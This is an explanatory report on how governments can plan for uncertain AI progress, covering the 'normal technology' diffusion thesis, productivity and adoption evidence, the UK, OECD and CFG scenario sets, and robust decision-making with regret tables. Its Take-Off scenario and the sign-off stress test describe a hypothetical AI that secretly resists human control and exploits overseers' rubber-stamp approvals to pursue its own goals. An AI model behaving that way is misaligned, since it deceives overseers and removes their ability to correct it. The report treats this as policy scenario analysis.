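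*AI as Normal Technology* separates methods, applications and adoption. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of an application. Adoption happens when people use the editor, and the editor's effects grow as they change how they work. Different factors limit progress at each stage.

Methods can improve quickly, but researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This point is the weakest part of the argument, because the transformer has kept improving without being replaced. Narayanan and Kapoor say how fast methods improve is not directly relevant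 to their conclusion.

Applications take longer because mistakes do harm in most real-world settings. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars crash millions of times to learn. Better cars could drive in harder conditions, where they collected better data. Employees also know much that their companies have not written down, so a developer may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even in each firm.

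Tests can miss these problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool that the software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor usually suspected an infection anyway.

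To adopt an AI product, an organisation's employees have to learn when to trust it, and its managers have to change workflows and decide who is responsible for errors. In medicine and other high-stakes fields, regulators also demand evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

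The essay also explains why automation might not cause a sudden economic jump. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. The remaining human work then makes up a larger share of the economy's value. This can continue for a long time, but the argument is weaker if AI learns the new tasks faster than people do.

### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

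Electricity is the main historical precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that its benefits barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The delay is closer to 20 years if counted from around 1900, when factories began installing electric motors in large numbers.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft, which saved them little. The large gains came after they gave machines their own motors and arranged the factory around the order of production. They also had to organise work differently and have workers with different training.

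Statistics can make such a transition look worse than it is. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a week, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the value of the process they are creating. Two years later, all 100 workers use the new process and produce 130 units. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

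The J-curve makes early productivity data hard to interpret. Weak growth in 2027 could mean that firms are preparing for large gains or that AI is not very useful to them. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, since an office does not need a new building to use AI. Interconnects, a blog about AI, places the technology in the first five years of a 50-year spread, but a few historical cases cannot establish such a specific number.

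### How much firms use AI and what they gain

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which accounts for much of the jump to about 18% at the end of the year. More than four in five firms were still not using AI three years after ChatGPT's release, although the survey counts a corner shop the same as a large company.

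Counting users can also exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to a survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults three years after they went on general sale, but they were expensive, and people who bought one may have used it for many more hours than people use generative AI.

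Software development is a harder test of the slow view, because programmers adopted AI early and the tools are good at programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers and compared their activity before and after. Tools that complete lines of code increased "commits", or saved changes, by 40%. The total increase was 140% when developers also used interactive coding agents, and 180% when they added agents that work autonomously.

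The gains shrank as code went from development to release and use. MIT Sloan reports that developers started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of the standard formula, with the two kinds of effort equally important and human effort fixed, output is:

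Y = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of AI effort relative to its starting level. Raising A to 2.8 would raise output by 24%, but even an infinite A would raise it by only 26%. Beyond 2.8, further improvements in AI coding would add almost nothing until somebody also sped up the human part.

This is good evidence that faster work on one task doesn't carry over fully to the finished product, but it is less clear evidence that AI brings little benefit. People have limited time for apps, so total usage might stay flat even if apps became much better, and marketplaces don't include software that firms write for their own use. A 30% rise in releases is also a large gain for an industry to get from one set of tools.

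The same research shows how quickly the effects can change. An earlier estimate in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* was that AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024. All of that gain came from experienced programmers, even though beginners used AI for more of their code.

### What economists expect from slow and rapid progress

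Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy under different assumptions about AI. Their final sample, gathered between October 2025 and February 2026, included 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents considered three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The table gives the average probability that economists assigned to each scenario and their median forecasts of annual growth in labour productivity.

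| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Productivity growth, 2030 | Productivity growth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Economists' median forecast, with no scenario assumed, was that GDP would grow 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Under rapid AI progress, they expected 3.3% in the first period and 3.5% in the second. Those higher rates would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% a year would, but they are far below the growth of around 30% a year that some economic models of advanced AI produce. AI experts expected 5.3% in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

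Economists most often attributed these modest numbers to slow and uneven diffusion, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it would arrive. A finance ministry with a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would therefore still face most of the disagreement about growth.

The forecasts have weaknesses. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists were also unsure about the rapid scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1–7% for growth in the late 2040s. Because many of them reasoned from the same historical cases as Narayanan and Kapoor, their agreement with the essay does not independently confirm it.

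### Whether capable AI could remove the barriers

AI that matched skilled office workers could do much of the work of adapting a firm to use it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It could connect itself to the firm's records, train the staff and draft the documents that a regulator requires. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

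Some critics doubt that AI must learn each industry separately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the possibility that a superhuman AI programmer would have general skills, such as planning, that let it advance quickly in other fields with little feedback. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply to the essay, accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption of today's unreliable tools is weak evidence about how fast firms would adopt a system that needed little supervision.

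However, even more capable AI cannot remove every barrier to adoption. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a new system, four for installation and training and six for clinical trials, approval and agreement on liability. If AI cut the first part to three months, adoption would still take more than six years. Patients need time to respond to treatment, and legislators may want people to remain responsible for certain decisions. The reply is therefore stronger for software firms and back offices than for hospitals and courts. A labour ministry could see some occupations change rapidly while national statistics barely moved.

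### How to plan if effects are slow

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regulating particular uses of AI, mostly through each industry's existing regulators. American regulators, for example, let companies test self-driving cars under light supervision but could take away their licences. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo.

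The rules need to be specific. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", a program that reads scanned forms could face the same duties as one that rejects claims. If rules treat a system as fully automated unless a person approves each decision, they would also discourage other kinds of oversight, such as monitoring with automatic shut-offs.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends dealing with catastrophic risk through resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This includes early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical staff in government. The paper calls such measures "no regret" policies because they should help whether or not AI becomes extremely powerful. It also favours competition and open models, but acknowledges that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control,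 so it advises governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing them. In their view, nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model of how one would happen. They also argue that restrictions would be hard to enforce because the methods for building AI are widely known, and that dependence on a few companies would make a failure at any one of them more damaging. In a May 2026 post, they set a higher standard of proof for interventions that act on anticipated harms, restrict people who did not cause them or bypass normal lawmaking. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms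 such as deepfakes.

Slow diffusion provides little protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal with a capable hacking tool does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, but they still oppose drastic measures against misuse because they think defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers. A government could agree with them about jobs and still restrict models that help attackers more than defenders.

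### What would count against this view

The view that AI's effects will take decades can be hard to test. A later guide in AI as Normal Technology describes the core of the thesis as its account of how technology affects society, not any particular effect. Read that way, the thesis could be consistent with almost any economic result, so regulators need more definite signs of whether it is right.

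Economists surveyed without being given a scenario expected AI to assist about 10% of working hours in 2030, compared with 24% if progress was rapid. If the true figure is near 24%, and labour productivity is growing at more than 3% a year, diffusion will have been much faster than most of them expected. Software would offer an earlier sign of fast diffusion. If releases and usage began to rise as fast as the amount of code, the human bottleneck would be disappearing in the industry where AI is furthest ahead. Rapid adoption in medicine would be stronger evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the greatest delays where mistakes are most dangerous.

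"AI as Normal Technology," the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction clearly failed, it would undermine the essay's claim that people using ordinary tools already perform close to the best possible level at many important tasks. Experiments on charitable giving would not settle the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly.

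Other evidence would count mainly against the expectation that capabilities will slow. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research.

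## The case for planning with scenarios instead of a forecast

A regulator can watch for all of these signs but will have to write many rules before any of them appears. People who favour scenarios think no forecast of AI in the mid-2030s is reliable enough to base those rules on. They recommend describing several plausible futures, called scenarios, and checking how a proposed rule would work in each. Nobody has to believe that any given scenario is the most likely outcome.

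### Why a forecast may be too weak to carry a plan

A forecast can depend heavily on an assumption that nobody can check yet. In their paper for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. For their fastest scenario, they assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.7 months and so on, so any number of them fit within 70 months. On this assumption, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work in 2030.

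The paper acknowledges that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. Other values give very different dates.

| Change from one doubling to the next | When AI reaches this level |
|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 2027 |
| 10% shorter | 2030 |
| 3% shorter | 2034 |
| No change | 2037 |

Measurements can't yet show which row is right. The 3% and 10% assumptions differ by only about four months after five doublings, while METR's confidence interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about two doublings wide.

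Expert opinion does not resolve the uncertainty either. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who expected AI progress up to 2030 to slow somewhat or continue at its recent pace. But all nine thought a much wider range of outcomes was plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions.

Forecasts still help a regulator who can prepare for only one of two dangers this year and needs some idea of which is more likely. But a rule that will be in force for decades should not fail badly because one forecast was wrong.

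### How the UK government built its scenarios

The best-documented set of scenarios comes from the British government. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produced it with more than 70 experts for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

They began with 27 factors that were important to AI's future and highly uncertain, such as how well people would be able to interpret models and whether countries would bring supply chains home. They grouped the factors into five "critical uncertainties" and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each.

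| Critical uncertainty | One extreme for 2030 | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI answers requests under human oversight | An early AGI sets its own goals and acts without human input |
| Ownership and access | Large technology companies control most models | Start-ups and open-source developers run many models locally |
| Safety | Safety methods keep pace with AI | Companies deploy AI before fully evaluating it |
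| Use | AI plays a small part in daily life | People and firms rely on AI for many daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Choosing one of the two outcomes in each of the five rows gives 32 possible futures. That is too many to plan for, and some are implausible. GO-Science removed those with morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into variables, lists the values each can take and rules out combinations that conflict.

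Analysts save work by comparing outcomes two at a time. The table contains 40 pairs of outcomes from different rows, and rejecting any one pair removes eight of the 32 futures. For example, experts who thought people would never rely heavily on very basic AI could reject all eight futures that combined the two.

The experts then voted for the futures they found most diverse and informative among the thirteen that remained, and GO-Science kept five. Because they weren't voting on likelihood, the most likely future may not be among the five. Officials turned each of the five into a full story and scored it from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, which restored some of the detail that the either-or choices had removed.

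The five stories were:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** developers release powerful open-source models, and accidents and misuse do serious harm.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** technology companies sell specialised systems that automate many jobs.
- **AI "Wild West":** many organisations run moderately capable systems, and criminals get tools made for them.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** one system may be so general that nobody can evaluate everything it does.
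- **AI Disappoints:** AI improves slowly and investors lose interest.

The scenarios include no new UK government policy, so that officials can use them to test possible policies. GO-Science also left out futures in which things go mostly well, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. All five scenarios therefore contain serious problems, and readers can't infer how likely harm is from the number of scenarios in which AI causes it.

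### The 2026 update and its outlooks to 2040

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios based on the same method. It had six critical uncertainties, with job losses separated from adoption because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. A high score for security means AI is fairly safe, and a high score for displacement means many people lose their jobs.

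| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.)

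Even AI with a capability score of 1 is well beyond the AI of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, but AI writes nearly all computer code. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work, and most firms limit what AI may do on its own. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but anyone can download models almost as good as the best. These downloadable models are cheap and help many businesses, but criminals use them faster than defenders can respond.

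The next two scenarios also assume the same level of capability. In both, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, including projects that take a person a month or more. In Augmented Growth, people supervise the AI and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace many of their workers, only half of whom find new jobs, and two American companies supply most of the AI. A labour ministry that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 still would not know which of the two to prepare for.

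In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system secretly resists human control. Governments and companies dismiss the warning signs because they are racing their rivals.

Each scenario also has an outlook to 2040. If firms remain slow to adopt AI after Slow Burn, AI's economic effect could resemble that of office computers in the 1990s. After Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by up to a third during the 2030s, which is at most about 2.9% a year. After Transformation Economy, machines look increasingly likely to take over much physical work by 2040.

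The outlooks cover the years that matter most for a ten-year plan, but they are only a few paragraphs long and have no scores. They also allow one scenario to turn into another. A breakthrough could catch institutions off guard after Slow Burn, and AI could fully automate AI research after Transformation Economy. A country might therefore be in Slow Burn in 2030 and something close to Take-Off in 2036.

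### What has happened since 2023

In an annex, the Government Office for Science pairs each new scenario with the most similar one from its first set, and the changes show where officials revised their views. The office did not assess how well the first scenarios matched later events.

"AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because officials no longer thought AI was likely to be a clear disappointment. Even if models improved more slowly, companies could find new uses for the ones they had. Events so far support this change. Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

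AI also passed the low end of the original capability range early. The low end for 2030 was a system limited to "call and response" with human oversight. By 2026, AI agents were already planning and carrying out long tasks with little human help. Anyone who had planned only for the low end would have been wrong four years before 2030.

Other expectations have held up better. Four of the five original scenarios scored 1 or 2 for global cooperation. Since then, China has become the leader in open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and the United States has shifted its emphasis from safety to growth. GO-Science also expected a few companies to stay at or near the frontier, and they have. This is only modest evidence for the method, because a set of scenarios ranging from disappointment to AGI will include almost any outcome.

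The set became less useful when officials merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off. In 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use, whereas Take-Off scores 4 for adoption. No current scenario therefore combines very capable AI with slow adoption, which is the future that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument describes. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could produce this combination, but a department that tests its plans only against the five current scenarios will miss it.

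### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues concentrate on what AI can do and say much less about how society responds. They score AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling physical objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on every ability. The table shows two of the scores for 2030, along with the length of software task that AI completes half the time.

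| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software task, mid-2030 | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | Speed of airliners |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 | 2 | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | 4 | 3 | Computer chips |
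| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month | 5 | 4 | DNA sequencing |

The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so the days in its task lengths last 24 hours. A 24-day task is therefore about 580 hours of work, or three and a half months in an ordinary job.

AI has already exceeded the first trajectory on software tasks. If Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours doubled every seven months, it would pass the 48 hours in the second row by about March 2027. Other abilities may improve more slowly. Even in the fastest trajectory, the paper's extrapolation for self-driving cars reaches only one day of driving without human intervention by 2030.

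The paper uses eight variants to describe uneven progress. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems become more creative and better at checking their own reasoning, but struggle to learn anything lasting after training. In another, "Digital-Only AI", systems are very capable on a computer but poor at physical tasks. A regulator of hospital robots, for example, could find these variants more useful than the four main trajectories.

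### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether a single organisation dominates.

In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. In 2027, the leading company tries one last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and society has time to learn to use the tools it has. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. Researchers remove the model's safeguards within months, and hackers use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Governments had chosen not to restrict such models because their public services depended on them.

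A regulator who reads both endings can see that the same decision about open models looks sensible in one and disastrous in the other. But CFG finished the scenarios in April 2025, and their dates now look wrong. "Plateau" has progress levelling off by late 2026, when METR was still finding exponential growth in some capabilities.

CFG also used morphological analysis, but on a larger scale. It cut a list of 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible sets of answers. Rejecting one pair of answers as implausible removes 128 of those sets, so each such judgement matters a great deal.

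Some of those judgements are debatable. CFG rejected a scenario in which the United States and China race to develop AI but AI does not speed up its own development, because it thought governments would have too little reason to race. Yet the UK's Open Frontier scenario comes close to that future, with modest AI, export controls and conflict in East Asia. CFG also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered those futures unlikely.

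Mistakes can also enter at this stage. CFG's list of factors defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year, but its explanation for rejecting one combination defines it as at least a year. A slip like this could cause a plan based on CFG's scenarios to miss a possible future. CFG accepts that relying on judgements of plausibility makes the method less objective, and it asked outside experts to challenge its choices.

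### Testing one rule in the UK's five futures

The Government Office for Science suggests three ways to use its scenarios. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, which is called backcasting. They can add a shock, such as the failure of a safety test that everyone trusted. They can also stress-test a proposed policy by asking where it would fail.

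Suppose a government wants a named employee to approve every AI decision that seriously affects someone, such as refusing a loan, stopping a benefit or dismissing a worker.

In the Slow Burn scenario, the rule would be a small burden, because AI still needs occasional human help and most firms already limit its autonomy. It would mainly stop a few careless firms from giving AI more autonomy. It would probably also be popular, because many voters in this scenario distrust AI.

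The rule would be harder to enforce in Open Frontier, where thousands of small firms adapt free models for their own use and Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems. Sign-off would catch some honest mistakes at firms that obeyed, but it would do nothing about criminals, who cause much of the harm in this scenario.

The rule fits the Augmented Growth scenario best, because people there already review most AI work. But many workers in that scenario depend on AI and are losing their own skills, so after several years an employee might no longer know enough to spot a bad decision.

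In Transformation Economy, there would be too many decisions for employees to review carefully. If a lender's AI decided 10,000 applications a day, twenty employees working eight hours each would have about 58 seconds per application. Giving each application ten minutes would take about 208 employees. The lender would move the work abroad, give up much of the saving from AI or press employees to approve faster. The rule would protect some jobs, which a government facing mass unemployment might welcome, but protecting jobs is a different purpose from preventing bad decisions.

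In the Take-Off scenario, the rule would appear to work but fail. People still formally approve the most important decisions, but they "rubber-stamp" recommendations they struggle to understand, and the system uses their approval to pursue its own goals. Their signatures could even make matters worse if they persuaded the public that someone was in control.

A sixth test should cover the missing future, in which AI is very capable but firms adopt it slowly. Compulsory sign-off could be one reason for the delay. If a hospital's AI made fewer mistakes than its doctors, waiting for a doctor to approve each decision could harm patients.

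Based on this test, the government could limit sign-off to the most serious decisions and set a minimum time for each review. It could require firms to slip known errors into the queue and report how many their reviewers catch, which would reveal rubber-stamping in any of the futures. It could also accept other safeguards, such as monitoring with automatic shut-offs, where they work better than sign-off. None of these changes would be enough in Take-Off, where the government would need controls on the AI system itself before anyone deployed it.

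These verdicts are judgements, and another analyst might reach different ones. Experts chose the five futures for their variety, so a rule that works in three of them does not have a 60% chance of success.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own work. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry to check whether its versions were credible, and it extended them further into the future. However, it assumed high AI capability and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This made the exercise more manageable, but it also made it depend on a forecast. If AI progress slows, the department will not have tested its plans against that outcome.

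### Acting scenarios out and giving them probabilities

Officials can also act out a scenario instead of reading it. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials responding to a crisis involving advanced AI. RAND developed the "Day After" format in the 1990s for exercises about nuclear weapons. Acting under pressure can expose practical gaps, such as two agencies that each expect the other to take charge. The exercises are weaker evidence of what real leaders would do, because participants know nobody will suffer if they choose badly.

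Neither the UK nor the OECD assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held workshops that did assign them. Probabilities can help a finance ministry decide how much to spend on each danger. Without them, officials may treat every scenario as equally likely.

A detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true as written. If it needs six independent things to happen and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all six is only about 12%. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a probability to a broad condition, such as AI outperforming experts at most cognitive work by 2035, and using the scenario to illustrate one way that could happen.

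### How good is the evidence for scenario planning?

Vivid stories can make people overestimate how likely an event is. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though a suspension alone must be at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together. A minister who reads about an AI secretly resisting control might overestimate the danger in the same way.

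Using many scenarios does not necessarily correct the error. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes exercises in which experts considered detailed possible futures for Canada and Japan. The exercises made their forecasts less accurate. Many experts gave so much weight to each possibility that their probabilities added up to well over 100%.

Some evidence does favor scenario planning. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that it made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved their decisions. Supporters also often cite the oil company Shell, whose planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. But management students differ from officials writing a law, and Shell's success is weak evidence when few people record the cases where scenario planning failed.

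There is even less evidence on technology policy. CFG cites a literature review that found no standard frameworks for this kind of work, which makes results difficult to compare. The Government Office for Science reports that many departments use its scenarios, which shows that officials want them but not that their policies improved. A good test would compare similar departments with and without scenarios, and the results would take years.

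Supporters can reply that Tetlock's exercises measured how accurately people predicted events, while scenarios used as stress tests are meant to find weaknesses in a plan. The sign-off example revealed the risk of rubber-stamping without anyone having to estimate how likely Take-Off is. Planners can also make vivid stories less persuasive by listing the evidence against them, as Hobbs and colleagues do for each of their trajectories.

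The short time span is harder to justify. All three sets focus on the years to about 2030, when a law proposed now might only just be taking effect. Planners can partly solve this by treating the scenarios as conditions that could arise at any time. Some of the OECD's experts expected slow progress until 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of the fastest trajectory in a later decade. A regulator could test a rule against Take-Off in 2036 instead of 2030 by rewriting the details about companies, prices and international relations.

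Scenarios also leave a regulator with a difficult choice when no version of a rule is best in every scenario. One version might do fairly well in all five, while another does very well in three and terribly in two. To choose, the regulator has to estimate how much better or worse each version would be in each scenario, and decide how much a bad result in an unlikely one should count.

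## Testing a policy against many possible futures

Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, uses a computer to make these comparisons. The computer can test a plan against thousands of futures, whereas a scenario team usually considers a handful. The aim is to find a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the purpose of the computing as improving decisions rather than predictions.

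### How the method works

Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the available policies, the main uncertainties, and a model that calculates how each policy would perform in a given future. They then run the model for every policy under many combinations of the uncertain values. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails, change the policy to deal with them, and run the model again. The decision-makers then compare the remaining policies and decide which drawbacks they can accept.

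An early example is a 2000 study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, which the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad describe in detail in *Tough enough?* (2020). Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. Their model simulated a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy and, through it, one another's later choices.

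The researchers knew some of the model's inputs fairly precisely but had only a plausible range for others. The ranges allowed far too many combinations to run, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 to represent them. They then found the five uncertain factors that mattered most to the decision, varied those and held the others at their averages.

They found that the combined policy could work better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technology became cheaper as production grew or people could learn about it by adopting it. To use this result, a government would only have to judge whether those conditions were likely, not predict the whole future of the climate and the economy. As a last check, analysts search the full range of combinations for cases where their recommendation fails.

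### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

Thousands of results are too many to read one by one, so analysts use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches for a simple description of the futures where a policy fails.

Suppose a policy fails in 1,800 of 10,000 simulated futures. The algorithm might find that 1,200 of the failures happen when AI's time horizon doubles in less than five months and firms adopt new systems within two years. Analysts would say this description has a coverage of two-thirds, because it includes two-thirds of the failures. If 1,500 futures fit the description, its density is 80%, because the policy fails in 80% of them. A narrower description would usually have a higher density but miss more of the failures.

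In scenario discovery, analysts first find futures in which a policy fails and then describe them, which reverses the order of the UK government's exercise. This can reveal a dangerous combination that experts left out, such as very capable AI with slow adoption, provided the analysts' model allows it to occur.

### Regret and minimax regret

Analysts often judge a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. Under one rule, minimax regret, they find each policy's largest regret in any future and choose the policy for which it is smallest.

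In the following invented example, a government is choosing between three policies for AI:

- **Wait:** pass no new law and respond to harms as they appear.
- **License now:** require every developer of powerful models to obtain a licence.
- **Build capacity:** hire technical staff, gain the power to inspect developers, and pass licensing rules that take effect only if AI reaches agreed triggers.

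The table gives each policy's cost in billions of dollars, including the harm done by AI and the burden of the rules. The futures are the OECD's four trajectories. The number in brackets is the regret.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | 8 (3) | 40 (28) | 28 |
| License now | 10 (10) | 9 (7) | 7 (2) | 12 (0) | 10 |
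| Build capacity | 2 (2) | 3 (1) | 5 (0) | 16 (4) | 4 |

If AI accelerates, the cheapest policy is licensing, which costs 12. Waiting costs 40, which is 28 more, so its regret is 28. If AI stalls, waiting costs nothing and licensing costs 10, so licensing has a regret of 10. Building capacity is the cheapest policy in only one future, but its regret is never more than 4. No other policy has a lower maximum regret, so it is the best choice under minimax regret.

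This result depends on the triggers working. If AI accelerates and the triggers fail, the licensing rules start too late. Suppose this delay raises the cost of building capacity in that future from 16 to 36. Building capacity then has a largest regret of 24, compared with 10 for licensing. Licensing has the lower largest regret whenever building capacity costs more than 22 under acceleration.

A single pessimistic assumption can determine which policy the government chooses, even if officials think it unlikely. If they add "AI accelerates and the triggers fail" to the table as a fifth future, building capacity has a largest regret of 24, however improbable that future is.

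Analysts would then try to improve the policy, for example by having the government build capacity but also impose security rules on the largest developers immediately. This might cost 4, 5, 6 and 14 in the four original futures, and 20 in the fifth, where AI accelerates and the triggers fail. The revised policy's largest regret across all five futures is 8, which is lower than licensing's. It costs a little more than the original version in three of the four original futures, so the government would have to decide whether the protection is worth the extra cost.

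### What probabilities add

Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each future is. If the government is willing to estimate those probabilities, it can calculate each policy's expected cost, which is the policy's average cost across the futures, weighted by their probabilities.

Let p be the probability that AI accelerates, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. The expected costs are:

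Licensing: 12p + 8.67(1 − p)

Building capacity: 16p + 3.33(1 − p)

Here 8.67 and 3.33 are the policies' average costs in the other three futures. Licensing has the lower expected cost only if p is above 57%. If the triggers are certain to fail, 36 replaces 16 in the second formula, and the threshold falls to 18%. If the triggers have an even chance of working, the threshold is about 28%.

Waiting and building capacity both cost 3.33 on average in the other three futures. If AI accelerates, waiting costs more than building capacity, even if the triggers fail. Building capacity therefore has a lower expected cost for any p above zero.

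These dividing lines can settle some disagreements between forecasters. An official who gives acceleration a 5% chance and another who gives it 40% should both prefer building capacity if they trust the triggers. If both expect the triggers to fail, the official who gives acceleration a 40% chance should prefer licensing.

The chance of acceleration required for licensing to win also depends on how likely the other three futures are. It is 33% if the only alternative is that AI continues at its recent pace, and 67% if the only alternative is a stall.

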